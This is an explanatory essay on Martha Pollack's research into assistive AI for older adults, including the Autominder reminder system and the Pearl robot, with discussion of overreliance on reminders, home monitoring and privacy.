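# Martha Pollack on the ethics of intelligent assistive technology for older adults

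## Pollack's work on technology for older adults

Martha E. Pollack is a computer scientist who spent much of the 2000s working on artificial intelligence for older people with failing memory. She built Autominder with students and colleagues. The program reminds its user to eat, drink, take medicine and use the bathroom, and adjusts the reminders to what the user has already done that day. Researchers call such a program a cognitive orthotic because it supports a weakened mental ability as a brace supports a limb. Cognitive orthotics are a type of assistive technology for cognition, which includes any device or software that helps people with impaired memory, orientation or planning.

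A reminder program of this sort needs data about what someone does at home, and it intervenes in decisions that most adults make alone. Pollack saw that users might come to rely on the system too much and that their privacy might suffer. She wrote about these concerns briefly and as an engineer, usually while making some other point.

### From planning software to Pearl

Pollack studied linguistics at Dartmouth College and earned a doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania, where she worked on getting computers to handle human languages. She then worked mainly on automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs plan a sequence of actions to reach a goal and revise the plan when circumstances change. Her most cited work in Exaly's *Martha E Pollack* (2024), an incomplete citation index, is a 1988 paper on plans and practical reasoning, which has 755 citations, compared with 288 for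 the main Autominder paper.

In *Don't Forget Your Meds, Humanoid*, a profile in the alumni magazine The Pennsylvania Gazette, Pollack traces her work on technology for older adults to a meeting about what AI might do for them, where a nurse explained that many have serious trouble keeping track of their daily activities. Pollack had by then spent nearly a decade on theories of how computers could plan their own actions. She knew how to model a plan and monitor whether someone carries it out, which was what these people were struggling to do for themselves. In *Autominder* (2003), Pollack, Brown and colleagues trace the system's scheduling component to an intelligent calendar they had built earlier, the Plan Management Agent. The research thus treated an older person's day as a plan and forgetting as a failure to execute it, which helps to explain why the ethical worries, when they turn up,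 tend to look like further things for a planner to take into account.

Health-care and computer science researchers from Michigan, Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon conceived the Nursebot project in 1998, according to Pollack, Brown and colleagues in *Pearl* (2002). They first wanted a mobile robot for people with mild cognitive impairment living at home, and later expanded the project to include nursing homes, help for nurses, and assistants without a robot body. Pearl, the second of their two robots, had a specially designed head, laser range finders, cameras, a synthesised voice and a touch screen. Its two tasks were to remind people about routine activities and to guide them around a building. Guiding was a substantial task, since nursing staff in assisted living spent a good deal of time escorting residents, some of whom walked at about five centimetres a second.

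In tests at the Longwood Retirement Community in Oakmont, Pennsylvania, a robot moving at a fixed speed was almost always too fast or too slow for the person following it, and people got frustrated. Pearl's lasers scanned 18 centimetres above the floor and could miss the feet of someone sitting in a chair, so the team kept Pearl out of crowded places such as the dining areas.

An early version of Autominder ran on Pearl at Longwood in June 2001. The researchers wanted to know whether the two sets of software would work together and whether older people would accept the combined system. Pollack and colleagues report that participants were "uniformly excited", but add that these were volunteers and that people put off by such technology would not have taken part. The test was not designed to measure whether the reminders helped anyone. Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues (2002), in *Probabilistic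 control of human robot interaction*, report more than six deployments of the robot at an Oakmont care facility over 24 months. By 2005 Pollack's group had also tried Autominder with patients recovering from brain injury, but had not yet completed a systematic study of its effectiveness.

Pollack told senators at a hearing that Pearl cost close to $100,000 to build (Senate Special Committee on Aging, *Assistive Technologies for Independent Aging*, 2004). She did not expect to see it in people's homes soon. The group also put Autominder on a handheld computer and a computerised walker. Pollack later became president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, provost of the University of Michigan and president of Cornell University, where she is now president emerita, according to Dartmouth's *Martha Pollack*.

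### The case for the technology, and its three kinds

Pollack made the general case for assistive technology in a 2005 survey article for *AI Magazine*, much of which follows the written statement she had given the Senate a year earlier. People aged 65 and over made up 12.3 percent of the US population in 2000 and were projected to make up 19.2 percent by 2030, leaving proportionally fewer younger people to look after them. In one study of people living outside institutions, 38 percent of those over 85 had some cognitive impairment short of dementia, and another 27 percent had dementia. Most older Americans want to keep their own households for as long as they can. Nursing homes cost the country $132 billion a year, and the public programmes Medicare and Medicaid paid nearly 60 percent of that. Pollack argued that technology that keeps people at home longer would therefore be "win-win", improving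 their lives and saving a great deal of money.

The figures are much stronger evidence of the need for this technology than of the money it would save. Pollack gives the total cost of nursing-home care but does not estimate how much of it these systems would avoid, and she cites no trial in which one of them delayed a move into a nursing home. She writes only that the technology could "potentially" save these sums. In the Senate version, Pollack also asked the committee to look into a joint fund for the research, because the National Science Foundation did not pay for clinical trials and the National Institutes of Health had traditionally not paid for computer science.

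In the 2005 article, Pollack sorts the systems by purpose. Assurance systems check that a person is safe and doing necessary daily activities, and they alert a caregiver when something seems wrong. The simplest is a switch on the front door that sets off an alarm when someone prone to wandering goes out. A more elaborate one might learn that a person is usually active in the kitchen between 7:30 and 8:15, and flag a morning with no movement there.

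Compensation systems help people do things they would otherwise forget or get wrong. Assessment systems estimate how well someone's mind is working from ordinary behaviour at home, rather than from an occasional and possibly stressful visit to the doctor. One project recorded people's games of FreeCell, a computer solitaire game, and compared their play with an automated solver's to look for decline over time. When Pollack wrote, companies were already selling assurance systems, while compensation systems were mainly research prototypes and assessment systems were still mostly ideas.

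Her clearest example of compensation is COACH, a handwashing guide that Canadian researchers built for people with moderate to severe dementia. A video camera films the user at the sink, and software tracks a bracelet on the user's wrist to work out which step she is attempting. If she picks up the towel before wetting her hands, a recorded voice prompts her. The designers chose handwashing because caregivers find helping in the bathroom one of their most stressful tasks. In a field test, 10 people could complete 25 percent more handwashing steps without a caregiver's help when they used COACH. This is the only measured benefit to users in the article, and it is modest. The test was small and covered a single task, and Pollack does not give the starting figure, so it is hard to tell whether the gain was one extra step or several.

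Compensation also has a limit, which Senator Larry Craig pointed out at the Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing. After Pollack demonstrated the walker, which guides a disoriented person down a corridor with a red arrow on a screen, Craig asked how someone who had forgotten the way to the cafeteria would remember how to use the device. Pollack answered that pictures could replace words, and that a person might recognise a picture of a cafeteria without recalling the route. But she said he was right and that "after a certain point of dementia it will not be feasible."

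### How Autominder fits together

Pollack called most reminder systems on the market in the early 2000s "glorified alarm clocks". They beeped at a preset time whether or not the user had already taken the pill. Pollack usually illustrates the alternative, adaptive reminding, with a forgetful 80-year-old woman with diabetes who has to eat every four hours and take antibiotics on a full stomach. Autominder stores the four-hour limit and the link between medicine and meals instead of fixed clock times. If the woman eats lunch at 11:15, her next meal is due at 3:15, or slightly earlier if her favourite television programme starts at three. Adaptive reminding requires three pieces of software, and Pollack raises a question about each.

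The Plan Manager deals with what the user is supposed to do. It keeps the client plan, a schedule of activities and the time limits on them. Every activity has a start and an end, counted in minutes from midnight, and the plan consists of limits on the gaps between these points. "Take the medicine within an hour of finishing breakfast" becomes:

0 ≤ (start of medicine − end of breakfast) ≤ 60

Some scheduling constraints can be met in more than one way. For example, if breakfast and a bath cannot overlap, either the bath starts after breakfast ends or breakfast starts after the bath ends. Computer scientists call a set of such constraints a disjunctive temporal problem. To solve it, the program has to find times that satisfy at least one option in every constraint.

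An example in the 2005 article shows why this is useful. Breakfast should start between 7:00 and 8:00 and last 20 to 30 minutes. The bath takes 30 to 40 minutes, and both have to be over by 8:30, perhaps because someone is coming to drive the user to the doctor. If the user finishes breakfast at 8:00 and has not yet bathed, the program adds that fact to the plan and recalculates. The bath now has to start immediately and take exactly 30 minutes, and the medicine is due between 8:00 and 9:00. The program also recalculates when somebody adds or changes an activity, or when a time limit passes with nothing done. Pollack (2002) reports in *Planning Technology for Intelligent Cognitive Orthotics* that this nearly always took less than a second for days of about 30 activities.

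The Client Modeler tracks what the user is doing. It combines sensor readings with the plan and the time of day to calculate the probability that she has carried out a given activity. If the probability is above a set threshold, the program marks the activity as done. If it is in an intermediate range, the program may ask her, for example, whether she has just drunk her water. But Pearl's sensors detected little more than which room the user was in, and the versions that the group was field-testing by 2005 had no sensors at all, so the user tapped a screen to report that she had finished an activity. Pollack called this "obviously just a temporary approach". One weakness of this method is that a person who forgets her pills may well forget to tap the screen.

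To help the user get through her day, the reminder generator compares the plan with the estimate of what has happened and decides whether and when to issue a reminder. This component is called the Personal or Personalized Cognitive Orthotic in the 2002 and 2003 papers and the Intelligent Reminder Generator in 2005. It weighs four goals, one of which is to avoid overreliance, where the user depends on the system so much that she does less unaided than she could. In *Adaptive Cognitive Orthotics* (2004), Rudary, Singh and Pollack describe a version that learns its reminding strategy from experience, which they tested only in simulation.

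### What the texts contain on ethics

The ethical content of these writings consists of design goals, footnotes and short remarks on policy, scattered through a great deal of material on sensors and scheduling. None of them sets out an ethical theory. The sixteen-page 2005 article has no section on ethics, though it names overreliance as a design concern and briefly mentions privacy. For "some of the ethical issues", Pollack refers readers to A. J. Sixsmith's three-page 2002 chapter in a psychiatry textbook.

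The last of the surveys, *Intelligent Assistive Technology* (Pollack, 2007), is a two-page text for an invited talk. It covers the three kinds of system again and mentions neither privacy nor overreliance. In it, Pollack hopes that the technology will help people remain "more autonomous for longer periods of time". Pollack had used the word in the same way before the Senate, where increasing the autonomy of older people meant in particular enabling them to stay in their own homes. This meaning is closer to independence, the ability to manage daily life without another person's help, than to autonomy in the sense of deciding for oneself how to live, which a person who needs help with every meal can still have.

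Pollack discussed privacy most fully in her 2004 testimony. She called the concerns "crucial" and returned to them when Craig asked the witnesses how they would spend half a billion dollars. She also opened by saying that technology should never replace human caregiving. According to a student report of an undated talk at Dartmouth, she closed with the need for privacy safeguards and encryption once systems start recording what people do. The technical papers contain much less about privacy. In the 2002 planning paper, Pollack lists "data collection and surveillance" without comment among the other ways mobile robots might assist older people.

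Those technical papers raise the question of control in footnotes about which parts of the plan a user should be able to change, but they leave the mechanism to later versions of the software. Overreliance is the only one of these worries that Pollack's group had the program take into account when making decisions. Avoiding it is listed among the goals of reminding in both 2002 papers, in the 2003 paper and again in 2005.

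## When to remind, and the risk of overreliance

Autominder's reminder generator has to balance four goals. The user should know about the activities in her plan, she and her caregiver should be satisfied with the system, the reminders should not make her day less efficient, and she should not come to rely on them too much. Pollack and colleagues justify the last goal by arguing that a user who relies too heavily on the system becomes less independent than before, which defeats the purpose of giving it to her.

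If the only goal were to keep the user aware of her activities, the program could remind her of each one at the earliest time it may start, and repeat the reminder until she acts. But she might hear a reminder to use the toilet in the middle of her favourite television show, or get up to take her medicine and be told to get up again as soon as she sat down. She would also never start anything unaided, because the reminder would always come first.

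Pollack and colleagues suggest that efficiency and reliance are arguably special cases of satisfaction. This is doubtful for reliance, because a user may be happy with a system that does all her remembering, and a tired caregiver may be even happier with it. In an earlier paper, *A Plan-Based Personalized Cognitive Orthotic*, McCarthy and Pollack (2002) say that a reminder system needs to avoid overreliance only "in some cases". Their paper starts from personal organisers, and few people would worry about a busy professional who no longer memorises appointments.

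### How long to wait

The breakfast example from 2005 shows why the timing of reminders matters. At 8:00, the user still has to finish a bath of at least 30 minutes by 8:30 and take medicine by 9:00.

If the program waits even a few minutes to see whether she remembers the bath, she will miss the deadline, so a reminder at 8:00 makes sense however much one worries about reliance.

Reminding her about the medicine at the earliest time, however, would mean a second prompt at 8:00, and the bath would run late if she went to find her pills first. Holding the medicine reminder until 8:30 avoids this. After that, each minute of waiting gives her more chance to remember unaided but leaves less time to put things right if she doesn't. A reminder at 8:35 gives her five minutes after the bath to think of the pills herself and leaves 25 minutes in reserve. A reminder at 8:55 gives her 25 minutes to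 remember but leaves only five in reserve, and she may not hear it or may get distracted on the way to the cupboard. If the bath has to end by 8:30 because someone is coming to drive her to the doctor, she could be in the car by 8:35 with the pills still at home. Nothing in the example's constraints rules this out.

How long the program should wait before reminding someone depends on how likely they are to remember on their own, how likely they are to act on a late reminder, and how much harm forgetting would do. Forgetting a glass of water does little harm, so the program can remind them late or not at all, but missing a dose of an antibiotic is more serious.

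### Searching for a good set of reminders

Autominder starts with the crude schedule, a reminder for every activity at its earliest time, and improves it step by step rather than calculating the best delay directly. McCarthy and Pollack illustrate the method with a user called Rose, who is supposed to drink water eight times a day and exercise three times. Most of the reminders in her first schedule cluster early in the morning.

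The program then applies rewrite rules, each of which makes one kind of change. A rule may drop the reminder for an activity that Rose seldom forgets, move a reminder to the time she usually does the activity or later, or space out the eight glasses of water. Some changes produce nonsense. For example, moving the first glass to its latest possible time may put it after the second. A planner checks each new version against the client plan and throws out those that break it. The program scores the rest, keeps the best one, and repeats the process until the score passes a threshold or something in Rose's day changes.

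The program can delay a reminder for a critical activity, such as taking medicine, but it also rejects any set of reminders that leaves one out. For the most important activities, then, making sure the person is aware of them takes priority over avoiding overreliance. The earliest versions of the software gave no medicine reminders, because the researchers wanted to be sure it was correct before asking the US Food and Drug Administration for approval.

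The score depends on the number of reminders, their timing and their spacing. The part for number is:

(activities − reminders) ÷ activities

With 20 activities in the plan, dropping one reminder adds 0.05 to the score. The program also compares the time of each reminder with the times the user prefers and the caregiver recommends. It adds a fixed bonus for any reminder that comes after the user would normally have done the activity. This bonus is the closest the score comes to measuring reliance. McCarthy and Pollack write that such reminders "should increase client autonomy", and they seem to mean that the user gets a chance to act before being prompted.

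The score doesn't measure what Rose can do without help. McCarthy and Pollack acknowledge that their criteria "stand in" for the real goals, and say they planned field tests to check whether the two correlate.

They might differ, because the bonus is the same whether a reminder comes one minute after the usual time or an hour after it, although an hour gives Rose far more opportunity to remember. Dropping a reminder also loses its bonus. In a plan with 20 activities and a bonus above 0.05, a late reminder will score higher than no reminder (leaving spacing aside), even for something she would have remembered.

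The rule for dropping reminders needs an estimate of how likely Rose is to remember. Autominder was supposed to learn this from her behaviour, but the researchers had not yet built that part. Even if they had, learning it would have been hard for activities with early reminders, because when the prompt always comes first, the program has no evidence of whether she would have remembered without it.

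### Learning when to remind

Hand-written rules are also hard to adjust for each user, and they stay the same as her memory changes. Rudary and colleagues therefore tried reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones bring the highest total reward. Their program looked for the reminding strategy with the highest expected total over a day, using these payoffs:

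| Event | Payoff |
|---|---|
| The program issues a reminder | −0.6 |
| The user starts or finishes an activity with every condition met | +1 |
| The user starts or finishes it on time but skipped an activity that had to come first | +0.1 |
| The user breaks a firm time limit | −1 |

Rudary and colleagues give overreliance as a reason not to remind at the earliest time, but none of these payoffs measures it. The closest is the penalty for reminding, which they included because they preferred the program not to remind unless necessary. That penalty is the same whether or not the user needed the reminder.

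Even so, this simple penalty can produce the behaviour that the reliance goal requires. Suppose the user forgets an activity one day in four. The program scores 2 points when she does it on time, one for starting and one for finishing. If it never reminds her, it averages 1.5 points. If it always reminds her early, it incurs the penalty every day and averages 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If it waits until the last moment and reminds her only when she has not acted, it incurs the penalty one day in four and averages 2 − 0.15 = 1.85.

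The program learned to wait in this case and give a late prompt, which Rudary and colleagues call a "safety net". It learned to remind early for activities that the user always forgot, since waiting gained nothing. It needed about 10 days of experience to find the best strategy in the simplest tests, and about 30 with a realistic daily plan.

The late prompt works so well partly because the simulated user obeys every reminder at once, unless it comes too soon after another and annoys her. Waiting therefore carries almost none of the risk it does in the breakfast example.

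A more serious limitation is that reminders never affect her memory. The researchers set her forgetfulness, so she could not become dependent however often the program prompted her. In one 250-day run, they made her suddenly more forgetful on day 50, as if she had had a mild stroke, and then made her memory gradually worse. The program adapted quickly, which under these payoffs means reminding her more. If reminders had weakened a real user's memory, the program would have detected the same pattern and reminded the user more, possibly making the problem worse.

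### Autominder's own tests

The researchers tested the rule-based version on simulated users too. They modelled eight patterns of behaviour, which differed in how often the user acted without a prompt and how often she responded to one. They compared four strategies: reminding at the earliest time, reminding at the latest time, choosing activities and times at random, and using Autominder's own method. They ran each of the 32 combinations on two cases.

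Nursing faculty at the University of Pittsburgh looked at charts of the simulated days and ranked them on questions that matched the four goals. Pollack and colleagues report mixed results for the simpler case, where the activities did not affect one another. In the more realistic case, Autominder's strategy was clearly better.

This is reasonable evidence that the method produces sensible-looking schedules when activities interact, but weak evidence about reliance. The judges were involved in the Nursebot project and were giving an opinion on whether a pattern of prompts would make someone dependent. No one in the experiment could become dependent. The 2001 trial at Longwood involved older people, all self-selected volunteers, but the researchers do not report measuring what the volunteers could do unaided before and after using the system.

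A field study of a different system, Honeywell's Independent LifeStyle Assistant, came closer. The system monitored eleven older people's homes between March and July 2003 and telephoned with a medicine reminder only once it was clear that the person had missed the dose. Ho, Kiff and colleagues report in *A Model of Trust and Reliance of Automation Technology for Older Users* that the researchers kept tracking medicine-taking for two weeks after switching off the reminders. People who had responded well to the reminders seemed to keep remembering on their own, though the group was too small for a statistically significant result.

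However, participants in the same study disliked the calls intensely, and several learned to prevent them by opening the pill container on time without taking the pills. One of these people also used the system's report to check whether she had taken her medicine, so she could easily have misled herself. A reminder that people work to avoid may encourage them to trick the system as well as to remember.

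Ho and colleagues describe a further danger when the system itself fails. In a simulated medicine task, older adults were more likely than younger ones to miss a dose when the computer did not prompt them, and more likely to take the wrong dose when it gave bad advice. These errors happened often even when the computer was right only 67.5 percent of the time. The older adults had not necessarily lost any ability, and they tended to monitor the system more than the younger adults did. Ho and colleagues suggest that someone without a clear memory of her own medicine schedule cannot tell whether the computer's instructions are right.

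### What happens when the reminders stop

Reminders help people while they are using them, but overreliance concerns what people can do afterwards. *AppReminders*, a report on a trial of a memory app for people with brain injuries, cites a meta-analysis by Jamieson and colleagues covering 147 people with memory difficulties. Those who used prompting technology did better on memory tasks than those who had their usual care or a paper diary, by 1.27 standard deviations, a large effect.

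The best evidence on this comes from NeuroPage, a service that sent reminders to a pager. In a randomised trial, 143 people aged 8 to 83 used the pager for seven weeks. All had problems with memory, attention or planning, most often after a head injury or stroke. More than 80 percent of those who finished the trial did significantly better at everyday tasks with the pager than before. Most of them were still doing better seven weeks after giving it back.

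Fish, Manly and colleagues looked at this more closely in *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008). The pager helped both the people with traumatic head injuries and 36 people who had had strokes. After the pager was taken away, the head-injury group kept its gains, but the stroke group returned to roughly where it had started.

Neither result looks like overreliance. If the pager had made people dependent, they should have ended up worse off than before they got it. Returning to the starting point means only that the benefit did not last. Perhaps seven weeks of prompts helped some people establish a routine. But seven weeks is a short time to lose an ability, and these injuries do not get steadily worse as dementia does.

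Baylor University's *Older Adults Can Improve Prospective Memory Functioning Using Smartphone Technology* (2021) reports a more puzzling result from a four-week trial with 52 older adults with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Some participants learned to use an app that reminded them automatically, and others used a voice recorder to store what they had to do. Their tasks included telephoning a number on particular days and taking photographs at particular places. Participants with the app did better in the first week, as the researchers expected, but by the fourth week those with the voice recorder were ahead.

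Michael Scullin, who led the trial, concludes from this that people with cognitive impairments probably need further training to keep benefiting from a reminder app. The result could also be a sign of overreliance, since a voice recorder leaves more of the remembering to its user. But participants who used their reminder app more also did better on the tasks, which fits Scullin's explanation better. The trial compared the two aids while people still had them, so it cannot show what either group could have done alone.

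The largest recent trial followed 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment for 18 months. Ghani, Thant and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of the Digital App "Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology for Mild Dementia"*, compared usual care with usual care plus a tablet app that reminded people about medicine and appointments. The app did not significantly change whether people took their medicine or how they scored on a cognitive test. Quality of life was 0.75 points higher with the app, on a scale from 13 to 52, but the difference was not significant under the analysis the researchers originally planned.

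The trial also measured how well people managed tasks such as shopping, cooking and handling money, on a scale from 0 to 8. Over a year and a half, the average fell from 6.71 to 5.83 in the app group and from 6.65 to 5.88 in the other. These similar declines are only weak evidence that reminders don't seriously harm people's abilities, because many people hardly used the app. Half of the users with available data opened it 125 times or fewer in the first year, or at most about once every three days. About 40 percent of participants in each group had dropped out by the end.

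Using reminders too little may in practice be as common a problem as using them too much. *The Use of Cognitive Prosthetic for Enhancing Medication Adherence in Older Adults* (Bayer and Sterns, 2026) describes a small study of a talking companion for older adults with diabetes. Limited feedback from people who gave up on the device suggested that the daily reminders had put them off.

### Handing memory over to a device

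Laboratory research gives some idea of how overreliance might arise. Psychologists use the term "offloading" for storing something outside one's head instead of trying to remember it. In *Reminders Eliminate Age-Related Declines in Prospective Memory*, Ball, Peper and Robison (2024) asked younger and older adults to count the syllables in words while watching for certain targets. Sometimes a list of the targets stayed at the top of the screen.

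Without the list, older adults did worse than younger ones at watching for four categories, such as any kind of fruit. The difference disappeared when the list was available. Eye-tracking suggested that this was because the older adults looked at the list more often. In this case, relying on the reminder was a sensible response to a harder task.

Ball and colleagues waited until participants had learned the targets before telling them whether they would have the list, because earlier studies had found that people put less effort into memorising when they expect a reminder. If the same thing happens at home, someone who trusts Autominder to remind her about her pills may never properly commit them to memory. But Ball and colleagues also cite work in which older adults used reminders less than would have been best for them, apparently because they were overconfident in their memories.

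Even in a trial, it is hard to measure whether people are relying on a device instead of their memory. In *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program Delivered via Digital Voice Assistants*, Yiannis, Macpherson and colleagues (2026) gave prompts through an Amazon Alexa device to 15 people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment, and compared them with 15 who received usual care and weekly emails. After 12 weeks, the Alexa group reported using more memory strategies. Yiannis and colleagues acknowledge that this might reflect the device's own alarms, lists and calendars. The rise in the score could mean that people had become better at managing their memory or that they were relying more on the device.

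More direct evidence of skill loss comes from doctors who use current AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of these patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop.

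This finding doesn't apply directly to someone with dementia. The doctors started with an intact skill and could probably recover it by practising without the AI. A person with Alzheimer's disease will lose the ability to keep track of her medicine whether or not she uses reminders, and practice won't preserve it indefinitely. If she has to manage alone, she will also miss meals and pills in the meantime. The same amount of reliance is therefore easier to justify for her than for a doctor.

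But her condition also makes some mistakes harder to undo. If early reminders cause her to lose a habit she could have kept for another year, she may not be able to learn it again. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to give reminders to some people and not to others, then turn the reminders off for a while and compare the two groups. They would need both groups because a decline in one person's unaided performance could be due to the disease alone.

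## Monitoring at home and privacy

Adaptive reminding requires observing the user. An alarm that rings at eight every morning needs no information about her, but a program that waits to see whether she remembers her pills has to detect when she has taken them. The more closely the reminders fit her day, the more information about it the program needs.

Autominder's field versions had no sensors, which largely avoided the privacy problem. The program received only what users tapped on the screen, so they could keep something private by not tapping. But if a user took her pills and forgot to tap, the program might remind her again, and she might take a second dose. Pollack did not choose tapping to protect privacy, and she planned to replace it with a full network of sensors in the near future.

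### From the cupboard door to the caregiver

The 2005 article describes how such a network would work. Motion detectors show which room the person is in, and switches on cupboards and the refrigerator show when she opens them. Pressure sensors in beds and chairs show when she is lying or sitting down, and a thermometer shows whether the stove is on. She may also wear sensors that measure her heart rate and temperature. These devices send signals to a base station in the home, and a controller passes the data over the internet or a telephone line to a monitoring station or directly to a caregiver. The caregiver can check a web page for regular reports and gets a call, page or email in an emergency.

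A single signal reveals very little, so software has to combine several to work out what a person is doing. In her written statement to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, Pollack gave the example of a woman who opens the refrigerator, puts something in the toaster, and opens and closes the cabinet where she keeps her dishes. From these signals, Autominder would infer that she has had lunch. Most of the loss of privacy comes from combining signals in this way. Few people would mind a stranger knowing that a cupboard opened at 11:15, but months of such signals show when someone eats, how well she sleeps and whether her habits are changing.

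PROACT, the most detailed of these systems in the 2005 article, recognises activities from the objects a person touches. Philipose, Fishkin and colleagues developed it using radio tags the size of a postage stamp, which cost about 40 cents each. The user wears a glove containing a tag reader. PROACT treats making tea, for example, as three stages: boiling water, steeping the tea and adding flavouring. The kettle is very likely to appear in the first stage and the box of tea bags in the second, while milk, sugar or lemon may or may not appear in the third. The program calculates the probability of each activity from the objects touched and the time elapsed. It can build its models from plain-English descriptions such as recipes, so nobody has to write each one by hand.

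In preliminary tests with 14 people, 14 kinds of activity and 108 tagged objects, an average of 88 percent of the activities PROACT reported had really happened (its precision), and it reported an average of 73 percent of the activities people did (its recall). At these rates, if someone did 20 activities in a day, PROACT would miss about five of them and report about two that never took place.

At home, the two kinds of error would cause different problems. If the system fails to detect that the user has taken her medicine, it sends a needless reminder, and she may take the pills twice or her daughter may telephone in alarm. If it records a dose when she has only moved the bottle to reach the sugar, it sends no reminder, and her daughter's web page shows that all is well. The second error was less common in the tests but would be harder to notice. Collecting more data, with extra tags or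 a camera, could reduce both errors but may also make the system more intrusive.

### What a game of solitaire can reveal

Assessment systems raise a further issue because they use ordinary behaviour to find out things a person may not have told anyone. The researchers who recorded games of FreeCell chose it partly because older adults said they enjoyed it and partly because it draws on short-term memory and planning. A player whose results steadily worsen may be showing early signs of a decline she has not noticed.

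Pollack argues for these systems on the grounds that cognitive impairment often goes undiagnosed for a long time, although treatment and support are available. This is a good reason to offer people such a test, but a much weaker reason to run one on data they agreed to share for something else. A woman who lets her son see that she is up and about in the morning has not agreed to a continuous assessment of her mind, even though the same kitchen sensors might serve for both. The 2005 article does not discuss who should learn the result, or whether the woman should hear it first.

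Researchers are still working on home monitoring. *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Early Cognitive Decline* (2026) describes a study that uses motion sensors and tags in people's homes. The system records no sound or video, and it cannot track people once they go out. In an earlier feasibility study, older adults who lived alone were enthusiastic about the system as long as there were no cameras. Leaving out cameras protects people from being seen undressed, for example, but the data can still do harm because the study aims to detect cognitive decline from movement alone.

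### What the family sees

The Digital Family Portrait is the one design in the 2005 article that deliberately limits what the caregiver learns. An adult child keeps a picture of the parent in a digital frame, surrounded by 28 icons such as butterflies or trees. The size of each icon roughly shows how active the parent was on one day, so the child can see the trend over the past month without knowing what the parent did. Pollack describes this as a balance between the older person's privacy and the caregiver's need for information.

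Only the display protects the parent's privacy, since the sensors in her home still have to collect the underlying data. According to Pollack, the designers also planned to let the caregiver touch an icon to find out whether the parent had eaten or taken her medicine that day, which would weaken that protection.

At the same Senate Special Committee on Aging hearing, Lydia Lundberg, who owned a care facility called Oatfield Estates in Milwaukie, Oregon, logged in to its "family portal" over the internet as if she were the daughter of a resident called Marian. She showed the senators that Marian was in her room with the door closed and had been there for 47 seconds. Sensors in each room detected a badge that Marian wore. Staff wore badges too, so the portal also listed who had visited her and for how long. Weight sensors under the bed showed that she had gone to bed at about 9:30 and got up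 at about 5:20. Lundberg then brought up a night in December when Marian had tossed and turned more.

Senator Craig joked that this was "taking Big Daughter to a whole new level." Senator Elizabeth Dole asked what safeguards protected residents' privacy. Lundberg replied that the portal had a password, that the information was not medical, and that she could not see how anyone could use it to harm an older person. But minutes earlier she had said that changes in sleep could reflect new medication or depression, and that she hoped the same data would one day help predict strokes and heart attacks. A password also does not limit what a daughter or manager can see, and a manager could watch every resident in the house at once.

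Lundberg's better argument was that about half her residents would, by her estimate, otherwise be in locked Alzheimer's units. At Oatfield they could walk around the grounds because staff knew where they were. For a resident in that position, wearing a badge may be a reasonable condition for going outside. It is harder to see why she should also have to let her daughter see records of her sleep.

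Other witnesses suggested more uses for data from the home. Eric Dishman of Intel, whose colleague demonstrated a tag-reading glove, thought the same technology could fill in the records that nursing homes send to the government. Joseph Coughlin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that sensors could tell a pharmacy or supermarket when someone had run out of milk or not touched her medicine. He saw this as a way to make the technology pay for itself.

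### What Pollack asked for

In her written statement to the Senate Special Committee on Aging, Pollack called it "imperative" to address privacy "from both the technological and the policy perspectives". Privacy was the last of four challenges she listed, after sensing, adapting to each user and making the systems easy to use. She also wanted privacy experts on the teams that design the technology, alongside engineers, psychologists, nurses and representatives of family caregivers.

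This was sound advice, but Pollack made no specific proposal for either the technology or the policy. She didn't say who should consent to monitoring when the user has dementia, how long the data should be kept, or who should have access to it. Lundberg's facility kept everything, and her written statement says that relatives could look back as far as the day a resident moved in.

Dishman came closer to answering the question of access. Older people who tried Intel's prototypes overwhelmingly wanted to decide who got their data, and their choices varied. Some would let a daughter, but not a doctor, know whether they had taken their medicine. Dishman thought systems should make such choices easy for people "still cognitively capable" of making them.

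*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) points out that asking for consent once is rarely enough, even from people who can give it at the start, because people's cognition changes, staff come and go, and relatives visit. It recommends settings that people can see and reverse, with an easy way to pause the sensors. A pause button gives people more control than a form they signed years earlier, but only if they remember that the sensors are there.

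### How older people see it now

Recent studies suggest that many older people will accept monitoring, especially without cameras. *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* (2025) reports on surveys and discussions with 112 adults aged 50 and over, who became more comfortable with home sensors as they felt a greater need for them. The participants were responding between 2018 and 2022 to sensors the researchers were proposing, so their answers are better evidence of willingness to try the technology than of what living with it is like.

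People may also accept a system without thinking much about the data. In *I had eyes on me to help me* (2026), a study of older adults with mild cognitive impairment, many participants worried at first that a monitoring device would see them undressed. They relaxed when they learned that it captured only silhouettes. A 73-year-old man said that tracking his walking "steps on your privacy a little", but he had no concerns about how the device collected data. The researchers distinguish physical privacy, which concerns who can see one's body or home, from informational privacy, which concerns who can obtain and share the data. Capturing only silhouettes protects physical privacy much more than informational privacy.

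Monitoring affects relatives too. A man interviewed for *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care* (2025) had put a camera in his mother's room and felt uncomfortable watching her change her clothes. Another caregiver complained that a camera meant to stop his father from getting lost also recorded the rest of the family in the living room. People may also behave differently when they know they are being monitored. Some participants in *Older Adults’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness* (2025) became more active because a device was measuring their activity. That is probably good for them, but it makes it harder to assess how they normally live.

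*An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at what happens within a family. The researchers, including Elizabeth Mynatt, who had also worked on the Digital Family Portrait, put 33 sensors in the apartment of a healthy 81-year-old woman and gave her a smartwatch. For three months, a language model turned the data into a daily summary for her son. She had about an hour to delete sentences before he received it, and if she did nothing, it went to him in full.

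The woman had been happy to share everything when she saw samples beforehand. Her first complaint was that the summaries were inaccurate, but when she went through them with the researchers, she found almost no factual errors. Most of the sensors were in her apartment, so true sentences about her kitchen made it seem that she never went out, when she actually walked her dog three times a day. She also worried that comments about her heart rate would alarm her son, but he was not alarmed and wanted more detail.

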